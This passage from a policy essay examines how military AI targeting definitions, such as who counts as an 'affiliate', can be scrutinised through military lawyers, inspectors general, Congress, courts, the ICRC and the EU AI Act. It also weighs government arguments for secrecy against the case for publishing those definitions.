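Military lawyers advise on particular attacks and may object to a definition, but their commanders can overrule them. On the boat strikes, the lawyers must also accept the president's view that there is a war. Hegseth has replaced the services' top lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm, as Human Rights Watch reported in 2026. The Pentagon still reports civilian casualties to Congress, but it does not count people it classes as combatants.

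The Pentagon's inspector general has more independence and can demand internal records. The defence secretary may block an investigation to protect national security, though Congress must then receive an explanation. Inspectors usually ask whether the department followed its own rules, so their reviews resemble appeals about placement. The government used the inspector general's May 2026 report on the boat operation in its defence in *Burnley*, where a footnote cites it for the description of the targets.

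| Route | Can it examine the definition? | What it can make an armed force disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Yes, if the state accepts that the software is covered | Nothing to outsiders |
| Military lawyer | Only within limits set by superiors | Nothing to outsiders |
| Inspector general | Yes, but usually checks compliance | Internal records, unless the secretary blocks access |
| Civilian-harm office | Rarely, since it applies the military's own definition of a civilian | Whatever its commanders share |
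| Congress | Yes | Documents and testimony, through subpoenas, laws and budgets |
| Court | Yes, if the case gets past the procedural objections | Documents to the judge, and sometimes to the public |
| ICRC | Yes | Nothing |

### Congress and the ICRC

Congress has the strongest powers of any body in the table. In July 2026, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) described steps by senators to regulate and restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI. Wilbanks and Chappell thought that important gaps in civilian protection remained. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses had told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

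The witnesses' warning applies to definitions as well as to speed. An officer with an hour for each name can check whether a man is on the Hamas government's payroll, but he will still approve an attack on a rescue worker if his instructions treat everyone on the payroll as an operative. A law that requires human approval, or sets a minimum time for it, would help officers apply the definition more accurately but would not change it.

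In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. A committee that wanted to expose a working category could ask what the labels in the training data mean, who assigned them, and how many names would come off the list under the ICRC's definition.

They may refuse, and Congress would then have to use its control of funding. The Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for 'immediate' release of legal opinion* describes a provision in a December 2025 defence bill to cut Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over unedited footage of the boat strikes. Footage can help show whether a particular attack was lawful, but Congress would need the targeting order to learn who counts as an affiliate.

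The ICRC cannot compel disclosure and relies mainly on confidential talks with the parties to a conflict and public statements about the law. The introduction to its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), which covers decision-support systems, warns that new military technologies "often increase risks and cause significant harm". The ICRC has argued for years that decision-support systems should support human judgment, not replace it. Since 2021 it has also asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would not cover a list of names that an officer approves, even if the list used the same definition of a target as the banned weapon.

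### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than a right of correction. It classes many systems used for welfare, policing and migration as high-risk. Their developers must write down what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", what the system optimises and which assumptions they made. The developers of Rotterdam's fraud model would have had to state whether the label covered honest mistakes. Many public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system.

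Regulators can demand the developers' documents, but people the system classifies have no general right to see them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation would help a welfare claimant contest her placement and might also reveal a bad definition, though the Act does not give her a right to have the definition changed. Much of the official register is closed to the public for systems used in policing and migration.

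The main duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A Dutch parent will have better protection against a fraud score than a person abroad has against a targeting list, although the list can do far more harm.

### Secrecy, evasion and authority

Governments have a serious argument for keeping some of this secret. If an army reveals that it tracks people who change phones every three months, it may expose an informant or an intercept, and fighters will keep their phones longer. Common Dreams reported that the Justice Department similarly argued that releasing the boat-strike opinion would compromise intelligence operations and sources. The U.S. government (2026) also argued that the opinion recorded legal advice for the president's use as commander in chief. Presidents may ask for less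 of this advice if they expect it to be published.

An army can publish its definition of who may be attacked without publishing the signs it uses to decide who fits. "We attack people with a lasting role in the fighting" reveals nothing about phones or informants. A fighter who wants to escape that definition has to stop fighting, which is what the army wants. The US manual already contains such a definition. In 2014 an appeals court released a redacted legal opinion on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in Yemen, which made the legal reasoning public but kept intelligence hidden. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, the judge in the boat-strike case asked why the government was withholding its justification for the strikes after publishing similar ones.

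Definitions can be evaded too. If an army spares civilian contractors, an armed group may give its bomb-makers contracts. This risk is a reason to base the definition on what people do instead of their job titles. It is a weak reason for keeping the definition secret, since the group will learn much of it by watching whom the army attacks.

Sometimes an institution cannot state its definition of a category without revealing the signs it uses to decide who belongs. If it defines an affiliate as "anyone within three hops of a member," the definition and the sign are the same. The institution then has no concept of an affiliate apart from its data, and nobody inside it can say when the data are wrong. In that case, the need for secrecy is a symptom of the problem an auditor would be looking for.

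The Dutch government used the evasion argument to defend SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. It refused to publish the risk indicators because people might change their behaviour. A court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was important but stopped the system in 2020, holding that it was too opaque for anyone to check and violated the right to private life. An army has a better case than a welfare office for hiding its indicators, because wrongly sparing a fighter can cost lives, but that risk does not strengthen the case for hiding what it means by "fighter".

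A government can let someone it trusts see the material that must stay secret. Engelmayer's private review is one model. Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence against a person and challenge it on his behalf. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with him, so an advocate for the minibus driver might never learn about the threats. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that detainees must know enough of the allegations against them to give their advocates useful instructions.

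A cleared auditor also needs the power to act on the findings. Senator Kaine's conclusions from the classified order did not stop the boat strikes, and the public could not check them against the White House's denial. An auditor with a legal right to publish totals, such as how many targets were members and how many were only affiliates, would be harder to dismiss.

Governments also argue that elected leaders, not judges or statisticians, should decide who the enemy is. This argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not a federal judge. But elected leaders still have to act within the law, including the treaties their states have joined. The Australian government was elected, but it had no authority under Parliament's statute to treat an average as a debt.

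The argument also depends on voters knowing what their government has decided, and they cannot approve or reject a definition of "affiliate" that they have never seen. Congress has not authorised the boat strikes, and its members cannot openly debate criteria that the government keeps classified. If the president's authority to define the enemy comes from an election, that is a reason to publish the definition. Even if it had been published, Joseph and Samaroo could not have voted on it, because they were citizens of Trinidad and Tobago.
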